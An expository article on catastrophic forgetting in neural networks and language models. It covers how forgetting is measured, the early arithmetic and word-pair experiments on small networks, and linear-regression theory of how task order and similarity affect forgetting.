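# Catastrophic forgetting when a model is fine-tuned on one kind of data after another, and when curricula reduce coverage

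## What sequential training is and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of performance on earlier data, caused by training a neural network on later data. Older papers also call it catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in very small networks in 1989, and it is still a problem in training large language models.

Developers train language models in several steps, starting with a long one on a broad range of text. Shorter steps follow on narrower sets of examples, such as maths problems, program code or requests that the model should refuse. A data family is a set of examples that share a source, task or format. Training on one family can undo part of what the model learned from another. Estimates of how much is lost, and of whether training on all the families at once would have given a better model, depend a good deal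 on the measure used, and papers use different measures.

### How training on one family changes another

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each training step takes a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step on one batch after another.

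A model uses the same weights for every kind of data, so a training step that improves its answers on code also changes its answers on maths. Suppose a network has trained on family A and now trains on family B, and let **a** and **b** be the gradients of the loss on A and B. A small step against **b**, with learning rate η, changes the loss on A by about −η(**a**·**b**). The step therefore helps A if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and hurts it if they point in opposing directions. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduces a training method based on this test, which keeps a few old examples, computes their gradient, and corrects any step that would raise their loss.

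The approximation is good only for small steps, and it fails once training on A has converged, which is when it would be most useful. At that point **a** is close to zero, so the product is also close to zero whichever way **b** points. The change in the loss on A then depends mainly on curvature. It grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved, steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The first few steps on B may therefore do little harm, but the harm builds up as the weights move further.

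Training on a new task harms performance on older tasks more than researchers first expected. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a review by van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), describes a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. The updates did not cancel. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples alternate, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

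### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, selected dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Data is on-policy if the current version of the model generated it, rather than a person or another model.

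LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weight matrix and learns a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices together have 65,536 at rank 8. The low rank limits the directions in which the model can change, but it does not protect performance on the old data, because the addition merges into the weights and acts on every input, including inputs from families that the fine-tuning never touched.

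Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model's behaviour, as opposed to its weights. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is Σ p log(p/q), summed over the possible outputs, and it is zero when the two are identical.

### Sequential, mixed and in between

A stage is a stretch of training during which the mixture of data stays fixed. Sequential training, or blocked training, gives each family of data its own stage, such as all the maths, then all the code, then all the refusals. Mixed training (interleaved or joint training in other papers) shuffles the families together in one stage.

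Many schedules lie between these two. A curriculum is any deliberate ordering of the data, most often from easy to hard. It need not separate families, and can simply sort a single pool of maths problems by difficulty. Replay, or rehearsal, mixes examples from earlier stages into a later one. The review by van de Ven and colleagues treats it as an approximation to interleaved training, in which the loss on the replayed data is added to the loss on the current data, perhaps with a weight between them. The old examples can come from storage or from a model that generates substitutes.

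Two families of data conflict when they require different outputs for the same kind of input, and some of these conflicts cannot be resolved by any training schedule. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, constructed such a case by splitting one pool of maths problems in half and writing the answers as numerals in one half and as words in the other. No setting of the weights can fit both halves unless the prompt indicates which convention applies. When a score falls on data like these, the model may have switched conventions without losing any skill.

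### Coverage

The goal of training a general model is rarely the best score on whatever came last. It is coverage: performance averaged over all the data families the model is meant to handle, in their intended proportions. With wⱼ for the target weight of family j and Pⱼ(θ) for the model's performance on it,

coverage(θ) = Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(θ), where the weights wⱼ add up to 1.

Training uses losses rather than test scores, so the matching objective is to minimise Σⱼ wⱼ Lⱼ(θ). Mixed training that draws each family in proportion wⱼ follows, on average, the gradient of this sum. A final stage on one family follows only the gradient of that family's term. The model keeps its performance on the other families only if the weights do not move far during that stage, or if the last family's gradient happens to help the other families too.

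The same reasoning applies to a curriculum. If it drops easy arithmetic from the mixture long before ending on hard competition problems, training no longer optimises for arithmetic by the end. A curriculum that keeps every family in the mixture until the end avoids this, whatever order it uses within each family.

### The accuracy matrix

The standard method for tracking forgetting comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. Each family has its own held-out test set, and the model is tested on all of them after every stage. R(i, j) is the score on family j after stage i. The example below uses invented figures for three families and includes a row for a model trained on the same data mixed together.

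| | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage A | 80 | | |
| After stage B | 55 | 78 | |
| After stage C | 40 | 60 | 82 |
| Mixed training | 74 | 73 | 76 |

The final average is the mean of the last sequential row, (40 + 60 + 82)/3 = 60.7. The forgetting of a family is its score just after its own stage minus its score at the end: 80 − 40 = 40 for A and 78 − 60 = 18 for B, so mean forgetting is 29. Family C has had no chance to fade and does not count. Backward transfer is the change in performance on an earlier family caused by later training. Averaged over the earlier families it is the same quantity with the sign turned round, here −29, and a positive value would mean that later stages had improved earlier families. (The empty cells, scores on a family before its stage, serve to measure forward transfer, the head start that earlier training gives.)

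The mixed model averages 74.3, almost fourteen points more than the sequential model. But a test on only family C, which was trained last, would favor the sequential model, 82 to 76. Which model is better depends on how much weight each family gets. If family C made up 80% of the intended use and the other two families 10% each, coverage would be nearly equal, at 75.6 for the sequential model and 75.5 for the mixed one.

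Averaging the diagonal gives the learning accuracy, (80 + 78 + 82)/3 = 80, which measures how well the model does on each family just after training on it. Here, every diagonal entry is higher than the mixed model's accuracy on the same family. With T families, final average = learning accuracy − (T − 1)/T × mean forgetting, which here is 80 − ⅔ × 29 = 60.7. A poor final average can therefore come from forgetting or from never having learned the families well, and the average alone can't distinguish the two. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with 100% and 0%. Low forgetting isn't a reliable guide on its own either, because a model that learns nothing also has low forgetting.

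Real values can be about this large. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a 2026 paper, plain sequential fine-tuning of a Qwen3 model gave a backward transfer of −18.5 points. A single stage of training on medical exam questions lowered the model's score on school maths problems by 32.5 points.

### Variants of the same measure

Papers often define "forgetting" and "backward transfer" in slightly different ways. *CRAFT* (2026) reverses the sign, counts an improved family as zero and divides by the number of families rather than by that number minus one. On the invented figures above, this gives +19.3. *FreeMOCA* (2026) averages over all later stages rather than using only the last, which gives −27.7. The same model can therefore score −29, +19.3 or −27.7, so it is unsafe to compare values across papers without checking the formulas.

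A more substantial difference is which earlier score forgetting is measured from. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, subtract the current score from the best earlier score. In their example, a task's accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Forgetting from the peak is 0.3, while backward transfer shows a fall of only 0.2 because it ignores the rise to 0.8. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, also measures from the peak. Because the highest of several noisy scores tends to lie above the true level, this measure will show some forgetting even when the model has not changed.

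Much of what a language model can lose in fine-tuning was learned in pretraining, so the matrix needs an extra row at the top for the model before any fine-tuning. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) compares accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before the first stage and after the last. *InstructReplay* (2026) uses the mean decline across five general benchmarks, with any gain set to zero, and the largest single decline. Setting gains to zero stops an improvement in coding from hiding a loss in maths. Like using the peak, it also makes noise look like forgetting, because it removes random gains but keeps random declines.

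### Counting items instead of averaging them

The average score on a single benchmark can also hide losses. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after a training stage. The share of questions that go from right to wrong is item-level forgetting, F, and the share that go from wrong to right is item-level backward transfer, G. The change in accuracy is G − F, so accuracy can stay the same even when F and G are both large. They argue for measuring F and G separately because facts are not interchangeable, so learning one president's name does not make up for forgetting another's.

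Gains and losses almost cancelled out when Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, but 3.56% of the questions had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. The losses in *Synthesis by Design* (2025) were larger. A fine-tuned Qwen2 model fell 6.5 points on a maths benchmark, from 46.2% to 39.7%, but about 9.1% of the questions had flipped to wrong, so about 2.6% must have flipped the other way. The model therefore got wrong close to one in five of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Cho and colleagues report the percentage of initially correct answers that stay correct, which they call retention.

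The distinction matters when mistakes can do serious harm. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same average forgetting, although one newly misclassifies one item in ten and the other three in ten. The detector's gains on other apps don't help a user exposed to malware it used to catch.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because some right answers are lucky. If a model guesses at random on every four-option question, before and after, then ¼ × ¾ = 18.75% of the questions will go from right to wrong with nothing forgotten. Harmon and colleagues assume that on each question the model either has the answer or picks uniformly among the k options. Wrong answers are then a fraction (k − 1)/k of all guesses, and a test accuracy p contains a lucky part of (1 − p)/(k − 1). A flip by chance needs a lucky answer before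 and a wrong one after, which gives

F by chance = (1 − p before)/(k − 1) × (1 − p after).

The paper subtracts this from the observed F and sets negative results to zero. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question improves, observed forgetting is 10% and the chance part is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper prints "about 6%", but its own formula gives 8%.) The formula for backward transfer is the same, with before and after swapped.

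The correction assumes that guesses are uniform and independent between the two tests, and neither assumption is quite safe. A model with a consistent preference for option B will often repeat a lucky guess, and the formula then subtracts too much. Harmon and colleagues checked the result against a stricter count that included only questions on which two random seeds agreed, and the overall trends remained.

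### What the test itself contributes

A model's forgetting score depends on how the model is tested. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed backward transfer twice, once with the model's own output layer and once with a new classifier trained on its internal features. The first measurement often indicated severe forgetting where the second indicated very little. A lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the information.

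The prompt also affects measured forgetting. When Harmon and colleagues tested code-trained models without worked examples, the models tended to put the answer inside a piece of code, where the scoring software missed it. Adding a few examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent forgetting.

In older experiments with image classifiers, measured forgetting also depends on whether the test reveals which task each example comes from. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a network that learns the ten handwritten digits in five stages, two at a time. After the last stage, choosing between 8 and 9 is easy, but choosing among all ten digits is much harder because the network must also separate digits that it never saw in the same stage. Forgetting figures from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

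### What a fair comparison needs

Showing that sequential training is the worse choice requires a mixed-training baseline, in which the same starting model is trained on the same data in shuffled order. Forgetting figures alone are not enough. In an early experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on twenty versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data in sequence, backward transfer was a modest −8 points, but the final average was 53%, against 83% for the same kind of network trained on shuffled data. By the identity above, learning accuracy was only about 61%, so most of the gap came from poor learning rather than forgetting. With five passes per task, learning accuracy rose to about 81%, but backward transfer worsened to −40 points and the final average fell to 43%, while the shuffled network reached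 89%.

Every model in the comparison also needs to be tested on every family. For a pair of skills, Chen and colleagues train five models (the first skill only, the second only, one after the other in each order, and both shuffled together) and test all five on both skills. The single-skill models show how much each skill's data helps on its own. Training in both orders makes it possible to distinguish the effect of teaching the skills separately from the effect of which one came last.

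Each family has to have the same amount of data in every arm, and when comparing orders, the families should also be equal in size. Otherwise, reversing the order also changes the length of the final stage, which in Chen and colleagues' experiments was enough to reverse the conclusion about which order was better.

Total training must also match, which is hard to achieve. Cho and colleagues note that runs with the same number of examples and updates can still differ in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, because some examples are longer. Adding replayed examples to the new data gives the replay run more training overall, while replacing some of the new data with them gives it less training on the new family. A learning rate that shrinks steadily over the whole run can also skew the comparison, because the family trained last gets the smallest updates.

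Finally, a comparison needs several seeds, meaning repeated runs that differ only in their random choices. If single runs scatter with standard deviation σ and each arm has k runs, the smallest true difference that a standard test will detect four times out of five is about 2.8 × σ × √(2/k). If σ were 1.5 points, for example, that difference would be 5.9 points with one run per arm and 3.4 with three. Chance produces larger gaps when many schedules are tried and the winner is reported. Three families allow six orders, and if all six were equally good, the best of six single runs would still beat the worst by about 2.5σ on average. Retraining the winning order from the start guards against this, since Chen and colleagues found that a lead that seemed reliable over three seeds can disappear when the whole comparison is repeated.

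## The first experiments, on small networks

The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen wanted to know whether neural networks learn the way people do. Most network models of memory and language in the 1980s learned from all their examples shuffled together, which is rarely how a person meets new material. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen noted that researchers tended to describe the disruption of old learning by new learning as mild or easy to avoid. They tested this by teaching a network one set of sums and then another.

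### Ones, then twos

The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units (the layer between input and output) and 24 output units, with about 2,600 connections between them. It learned by backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient layer by layer. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, each digit in a sum was coded by twelve units, of which three neighbouring ones were on. The pattern moved along by one unit for each step from 0 to 9, so the digits 1 and 2 had two active units in common. Four more input units marked the operation, and the output used the same code for the two digits of the answer.

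McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. They then switched to 17 "twos" facts (2+1 to 2+9, and 1+2 to 9+2) and kept testing the ones. They counted an answer as correct if the output pattern was closer to the pattern for the right number than to the pattern for any other. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. It was about 20% by the fifth pass, 1% by the tenth and zero by the fifteenth. Performance fell in the first few passes even on 2+1 and 1+2, which were in both sets and so were still being trained. The same kind of network learned addition facts without difficulty when they were presented in random order.

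The coding partly explains why the loss was so rapid. The inputs 1+5 and 2+5 share six of their seven active units, and their answers, 6 and 7, differ by a single active unit. Training on 2+5 pushes the output for any similar input towards 7. Shuffled training soon corrects this by presenting 1+5 again, but a block of twos does not, and a small drift is enough to make a right answer wrong.

The result is easy to reproduce. Hetherington and Seidenberg built the same network, removed the two shared facts so that each set had 16 problems, and averaged five runs, where McCloskey and Cohen had averaged two. The mean number of ones problems answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five, close to the original curve. They pointed out that the learning rate, 0.25, was about seven times the recommended value for a network of this size under a textbook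 rule of the time. A high learning rate could make the fall look steeper when measured in passes.

### Word pairs

McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment could be compared with a 1959 study of people. Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. Psychologists call this an A–B, A–C design. Learning the second list interfered with memory of the first, but the loss was gradual.

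The two lists conflict, so McCloskey and Cohen added a context pattern to the input to show which list applied. With this pattern, the network learned every pair when trained on both lists together, but lost the first list when trained on them one after the other. The amount of A–C training that left people about 50% correct on the A–B list left the network close to 0%, and it tended to answer A–B cues with something like the C response. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024), a paper on human memory, draws the same contrast between people, who kept most of the first list, and the network, which forgot nearly all of it. A pass through a training set isn't equivalent to a person's study trial, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that people forgot gradually and the network forgot abruptly.

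McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the interference by changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training the network on the first list for longer than it needed, freezing some of the weights, and setting the output targets to 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. None of these changes reduced the interference enough to matter.

They concluded that some interference will occur whenever new learning changes weights that old knowledge depends on, that more new learning causes more disruption, and that the interference in these networks was catastrophic with sequential training but not with concurrent training, their term for mixed training. The third conclusion is the best supported because it rests on a direct comparison. The second is less secure, since later experiments showed that whether it holds depends on the new material and on what the network already knows.

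### Recognition memory

In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found much the same thing in a different task. His networks had to reproduce each input pattern at the output, and he used the accuracy of the copy to measure how familiar the item was. Items were presented one after another, as in a psychologist's recognition test. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. A single learning trial on a new item could cause serious forgetting, and adding hidden units did not help. The networks remembered items learned together in a group better than items learned singly, but still forgot much of them.

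As Ratcliff's networks learned more, they did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones, and sometimes they got worse. People improve at this with study. Measures of forgetting don't detect this problem, because a network can score well on all the old items and still fail to distinguish them from new ones. One explanation is that a network that has learned to copy enough patterns will copy almost anything, including items it has never seen.

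Both effects also occur with real data. Robins (1998), in *Solutions to the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem*, used four measurements of each iris flower. A small network learned to reproduce the measurements of 30 flowers of one species, then those of 20 flowers of another species, one flower at a time. Averaged over 50 repetitions, its error on the first 30 jumped after a single new flower and kept rising as more were added.

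### Overlapping representations

These experiments showed that the loss happens, but not why it is so severe. The most influential early explanation, from *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991), was that different inputs produce overlapping patterns of hidden-unit activity. A look-up table stores each item in its own slot, so adding an item doesn't disturb the others, but the table cannot answer a question it has not seen before. A network spreads each item over many hidden units that other items also use, which lets it generalise but also lets new items damage old ones.

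French measured the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller of their two activations at each hidden unit and averaging across the units. If one input produces the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Two inputs that activate entirely different units have an overlap of zero.

The update rule shows why this matters. Backpropagation changes the weight from a hidden unit to an output unit in proportion to the hidden unit's activation and to the error at the output. Looking only at the weights into the output layer, one step on a new item therefore shifts the total input to that output unit, when the network next sees an old item, by

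η × δ × Σᵢ hᵢ(new) hᵢ(old),

where η is the learning rate, δ is the error signal on the new item and hᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i. The shift is large when the two items use the same hidden units and the network's answer to the new item is badly wrong. It vanishes if either factor is zero. (In linear models the sum becomes a matter of the angle between inputs.) French made the same point at a 1993 workshop. According to French's report, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, forgetting is at its worst when high overlap combines with a large output error. Robins describes the worst case as new inputs that resemble the old ones but need very different outputs, which is a fair description of the A–B, A–C task.

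To test the idea, French added a training step called activation sharpening. It raises the activation of the few most active hidden units and lowers the rest, then adjusts the weights below the hidden layer to match. With a sharpening factor of 0.2, an activation A becomes A + 0.2(1 − A) in the most active units and A − 0.2A in the others, so 0.6 in one of the most active units rises to 0.68, and 0.4 in one of the others falls to 0.32. Over many steps, the network comes to represent each input with a few strongly active units.

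French trained networks with eight hidden units on eleven associations, taught them a twelfth, and then counted how many training cycles they needed to relearn one of the original eleven. He averaged the counts over twenty runs.

| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn an old association |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

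French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the larger averages may be too low. The best setting fits a rule he suggested, which is to choose the smallest number of units that gives every input its own combination. With eight hidden units, there are only eight ways to pick one, too few for eleven associations, but 28 ways to pick two.

Overlap and relearning time rose and fell together, which supports the explanation, but the experiment measured relearning rather than retention. The networks always did very badly the first time French tested them on an old association. Robins, reviewing this and similar methods, says sharpening only makes old items quicker to retrain and does not stop new items from disrupting them.

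### The cost of reducing overlap

In 1991, French thought a trade-off between forgetting and generalisation was inevitable, because a network that uses fewer units for each input has less information to generalise from. He had not yet measured this trade-off.

Later evidence was mixed. Robins reports that by 1994 French had found several drawbacks of sparse hidden patterns, in which few units are active. They made the network worse at generalising and telling inputs apart, and in some circumstances they increased forgetting, because fewer distinct sparse patterns are available. French had already said at the 1993 workshop that sharpening did not work on large data sets, for the same reason.

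Stephan Lewandowsky presented more favourable results at that workshop. In his simulations, activation sharpening could reduce interference without harming generalisation. Generalisation did suffer in a different kind of network, where each hidden unit responds only to inputs from its own small region and the designer shrinks the regions until they no longer overlap. Some ways of reducing overlap therefore worsen generalisation, but the simulations don't show that every method must.

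### The savings test

Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the arithmetic result but doubted that the network had lost everything it had learned about the ones, because a network can answer every ones problem wrongly and still hold information about them in its weights. To test for this, they borrowed a method from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the 1880s. If relearning something takes less effort than learning it did, some memory of it must have survived. The reduction in effort is called the savings.

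They trained a network on the ones for 40 passes and then on the twos for 40 more, after which it got about 12.5% of the ones correct. Then they trained it on the ones together with the threes, which it had never seen. Over the first 25 passes, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network trained on both sets from the start learned both equally easily, so the advantage came from the earlier training, and the first network had not completely lost the ones.

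The network also recovered quickly, getting 86.3% of the ones right after three passes of retraining and 97.5% after five. But the threes improved about as quickly over the first five passes, so much of the early recovery must have come from a general readiness to learn sums rather than from memory of the ones. Memory specific to the ones showed up only in the longer comparison.

A larger network gave a similar result for a single word. After it had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words, Hetherington and Seidenberg gave it twenty extra trials on "pint". Its error on "tint", which is spelled almost the same but has a different vowel sound, went up. Two more trials on "tint" brought the error below its original level.

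French and the other workshop speakers went on to use savings as their measure of forgetting, and the same reasoning applies to recovery tests on language models. But savings don't measure how accurate a model is before it is retrained. A developer who can easily retrain the model may care mostly about savings, while someone using it as it stands gets wrong answers. Later work also found forgetting in small networks that quick retraining did not repair.

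### Gradual schedules and prior knowledge

Hetherington and Seidenberg also objected that schools don't teach arithmetic in separate blocks. Children practise old problems while they learn new ones. So the researchers tried a schedule of five stages, each ten passes long, that gradually introduced new sets of sums and phased out older sets. The ones set was present in the first four stages and absent from the fifth.

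Performance on the ones dipped slightly when the twos were introduced, then recovered quickly, and by the fourth stage the disturbance was noticeably smaller. Thirty-five passes after practice on the ones had stopped, and after 2,730 presentations of other problems, the network still got 91% of the ones right. In the strictly blocked version, it had lost more than 80% of them within five passes.

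Rehearsal clearly helped during the first four stages, but it cannot have directly caused what happened in the 35 passes without any ones. By then the network had been trained on four different sets of sums together, and its weights may have come to handle addition more generally, so that later sums required smaller changes. The experiment did not test this explanation.

In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington argued that people, unlike these networks, do not start a new task with random weights. They first trained a network on a large random sample from a highly structured domain, such as English words, then trained it on new items of the same type in sequence. With this pretraining, catastrophic interference virtually disappeared.

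There are two explanations for this, and both could be true. According to French's workshop report and Robins's review, prior training leads the network to give new items more separate hidden patterns, which reduces overlap and so makes the sum in the formula above small. The other explanation is that a network already familiar with the regularities of a domain gets new items nearly right, so the error δ is small and the weights hardly need to change.

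Hetherington measured forgetting by savings in the work he presented at the workshop, so the near-elimination of interference refers to relearning time, and accuracy may still have dipped. Robins, though, counts pretraining among the methods that can prevent forgetting altogether, if it is relevant to both the old and new items.

### From 2,600 connections to billions

These experiments show that sequential training can destroy knowledge that mixed training would have kept, and that nothing in gradient descent on shared weights prevents this. Large language models still learn by that method, so the same can happen to them.

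These experiments do not establish how much a large model will forget. The small networks started from random weights and memorised a few dozen items, and the researchers tested them on the same items. A language model is already pretrained before fine-tuning, and developers usually test it on questions it has not seen. It is more like McRae and Hetherington's pretrained network than McCloskey and Cohen's network.

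Modern experiments suggest that this difference matters. *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022) found that large pretrained image and language networks were much more resistant to forgetting than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. In the early work, McCloskey and Cohen, Ratcliff, and Hetherington and Seidenberg all varied the number of hidden units and saw no real improvement, but their networks had no broad pretraining for the extra units to use.

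The shrinking disturbance in the five-stage arithmetic schedule also has a modern parallel. Davidson (2020), in *Sequential Mastery of Multiple Visual Tasks*, trained a standard network on one visual task after another while keeping it proficient at the earlier ones. As the network mastered more tasks, it learned new ones faster and forgot less of the earlier ones.

Pretraining has not removed the problem, however. The Qwen3 model that got much worse at school maths after training on medical exam questions was pretrained. McRae and Hetherington's finding applied to new items that follow the same regularities as the old ones, and much fine-tuning data does not. It may use a different answer format, or train the model to refuse requests it used to help with. This is closer to the A–B, A–C task, which pairs familiar inputs with new outputs, and forgetting should be worst in such cases if the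 overlap account is right.

Hetherington and Seidenberg were cautious about both their own simulations and McCloskey and Cohen's. They described each simulation as one point in a very large space of possible networks, learning procedures and training schedules, and doubted that toy problems could show how serious the interference is in general. They suggested analyzing mathematically why networks behave as they do, and building models of realistic tasks.

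## What linear models prove about order and forgetting

The mathematical analysis that Hetherington and Seidenberg asked for is easiest in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. It has no hidden layer, so its representation of an input never changes, and simple geometry gives the exact effect of each training stage. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) used this geometry to work out how much a linear model can forget in the best and worst cases.

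### Training as projection

The model has d weights, written as a vector w, and its prediction for an input x is w·x. A task, the usual term in this theory for a data family, is a set of inputs with a target output for each. Evron and colleagues assume that each task has fewer independent inputs than the model has weights, so many settings of the weights fit it perfectly, and that at least one setting, w\*, fits every task at once. Because the tasks never conflict, mixed training can fit them all, and any error that remains after sequential training is due to the sequence.

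For a single example, the gradient of the squared loss is a multiple of the input x, so training on a task moves the weights only along that task's inputs. If training continues until the task fits perfectly, the weights stop at the nearest setting that fits it. Now let e = w − w\* be the error in the weights. Because w\* fits the task too, the stage has removed the part of e that lies along the task's inputs and left the rest alone:

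e after the stage = P × (e before the stage),

where P is the projection that removes that part. After k stages, the error is Pₖ…P₂P₁ applied to the starting error.

The loss on an earlier task depends only on the part of e that lies along that task's inputs. This part was zero when training on that task ended. A later projection removes a different part of e, and the model forgets the earlier task if what remains lies partly along that task's inputs again.

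Suppose a model has two weights, whose true values are (1, 1). Task 1 has one input, (1, 0), with target 1. Task 2 has one input, (0.71, 0.71), with target 1.41. Both inputs have length 1, and the angle between them is 45 degrees.

| | Weights | Squared error on task 1 | Squared error on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| After task 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| After task 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
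| Mixed training | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Training on task 1 changes only the first weight. The model's prediction on task 2 is then 0.71 too low, and training corrects this by moving the weights 0.71 along the second input, which adds 0.5 to each. Because the first weight was already right, the model now predicts 1.5 on task 1, where the target is 1, and the squared error rises to 0.25. Training on both tasks together gives weights of (1, 1), the only setting that fits both.

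Sequential training does worse than mixed training here, but better than stopping after task 1. The second stage halved the mean squared error over the two tasks, from 0.25 to 0.125, and brought the weights closer to (1, 1). A projection never lengthens a vector, so no stage in this model can move the weights further from the joint solution.

### How similarity affects forgetting

The same steps work for any angle θ between the two inputs. After task 1, the prediction on task 2 is too low by sin θ. Training corrects it by moving the weights a distance sin θ along the second input, and a fraction cos θ of this movement is along the first input. Therefore

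squared error on task 1 = sin²θ × cos²θ.

This is an exact version of French's rule, with the cosine as the overlap between the inputs and the sine as the model's error on the new task. If the tasks are identical, the model has nothing to correct. If they are at right angles, the correction is large but doesn't affect task 1. The error on task 1 peaks at 45 degrees and is only about 0.03 at 10 or 80 degrees.

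Tasks with many inputs have several angles between them, called principal angles. Evron and colleagues proved that a second task causes no forgetting, whatever the targets, exactly when all these angles are 0 or 90 degrees. They cite earlier experiments in which deep networks forgot little when the tasks were very similar or very different. They also cite an analysis of two-layer networks in which intermediate similarity did the most harm. Another theoretical paper concluded that the risk of forgetting is greater when tasks are more similar, a conclusion Evron and colleagues attribute to a loose upper bound.

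Repeating the tasks changes which degree of similarity is worst. Nearly identical tasks cause some of the least forgetting when the model trains on each once, but the error that remains is among the slowest to remove by repetition. Each further cycle through the two tasks multiplies the error on task 1 by cos⁴θ. At 45 degrees, this divides the error by four, and after ten cycles the error is about one in a million. At 10 degrees, the error starts much lower, at 0.029, but shrinks by only 6% per cycle and is still 0.017 after ten.

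The angle alone doesn't determine which task should come first. In the example above, the true weights lie along task 2's input, so starting with task 2 gives (1, 1) immediately and the model then forgets nothing. If the inputs stayed the same but the targets came from true weights of (1, 0), starting with task 1 would be better because it would lead straight to the joint solution. The reverse order would end with a squared error of 0.125 on task 2.

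### Long sequences of tasks

With more tasks, the damage can be much greater. Suppose the same task 1 is followed by 90 more single-input tasks, each with its input turned one degree further, so that the last input is at right angles to the first. Training on the last task directly after the first would cause no forgetting. With the other 89 in between, each projection turns the error by one degree and hardly shortens it, so the error starts at right angles to task 1's input and ends up pointing along that input. The squared error on task 1 is then 0.97, close to its value of 1 before any training.

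Evron and colleagues used a construction of this kind, with most tasks close to the first, to show that average forgetting can be almost total. After k tasks, each seen once, average forgetting can come within a constant times 1/√k of its maximum.

A task order can be chosen to cause forgetting, but repeating the tasks limits it. If T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, a linear model with d parameters has worst-case forgetting after k stages of at most about T² × min(1/√k, d/k), so forgetting approaches zero as k grows. If each stage uses a task picked at random, the bound on expected forgetting is about d/k, regardless of the number of tasks. Random order also caused less forgetting than cyclic order in a simulation with 128 tasks chosen to be hard for the cyclic order.

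These bounds are weak in practice. The d/k bounds barely limit forgetting in a model with billions of weights. The T²/√k bound doesn't depend on d, but it falls below the maximum possible forgetting only after T⁴ stages, or 10,000 for ten tasks.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved a bound on forgetting for random orders that no longer depends on d and is proportional to 1/k^(1/4). They showed that fitting a whole task to convergence is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on randomly chosen examples) on a modified loss. This let them bound forgetting by analyzing the last step of a long SGD run.

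They also proved the first bound on forgetting for a random order in which no task repeats. Until then, it was unclear whether random orders worked because they were random or because they brought old tasks back. The bound shows that shuffling alone is enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in the sense that forgetting tends to zero as the sequence grows. The sequence may have to be very long, though. After k tasks, the bound is 7/(k − 1)^(1/4) times a factor for the scale of the problem, and the fraction falls below 1 only after about 2,400 tasks.

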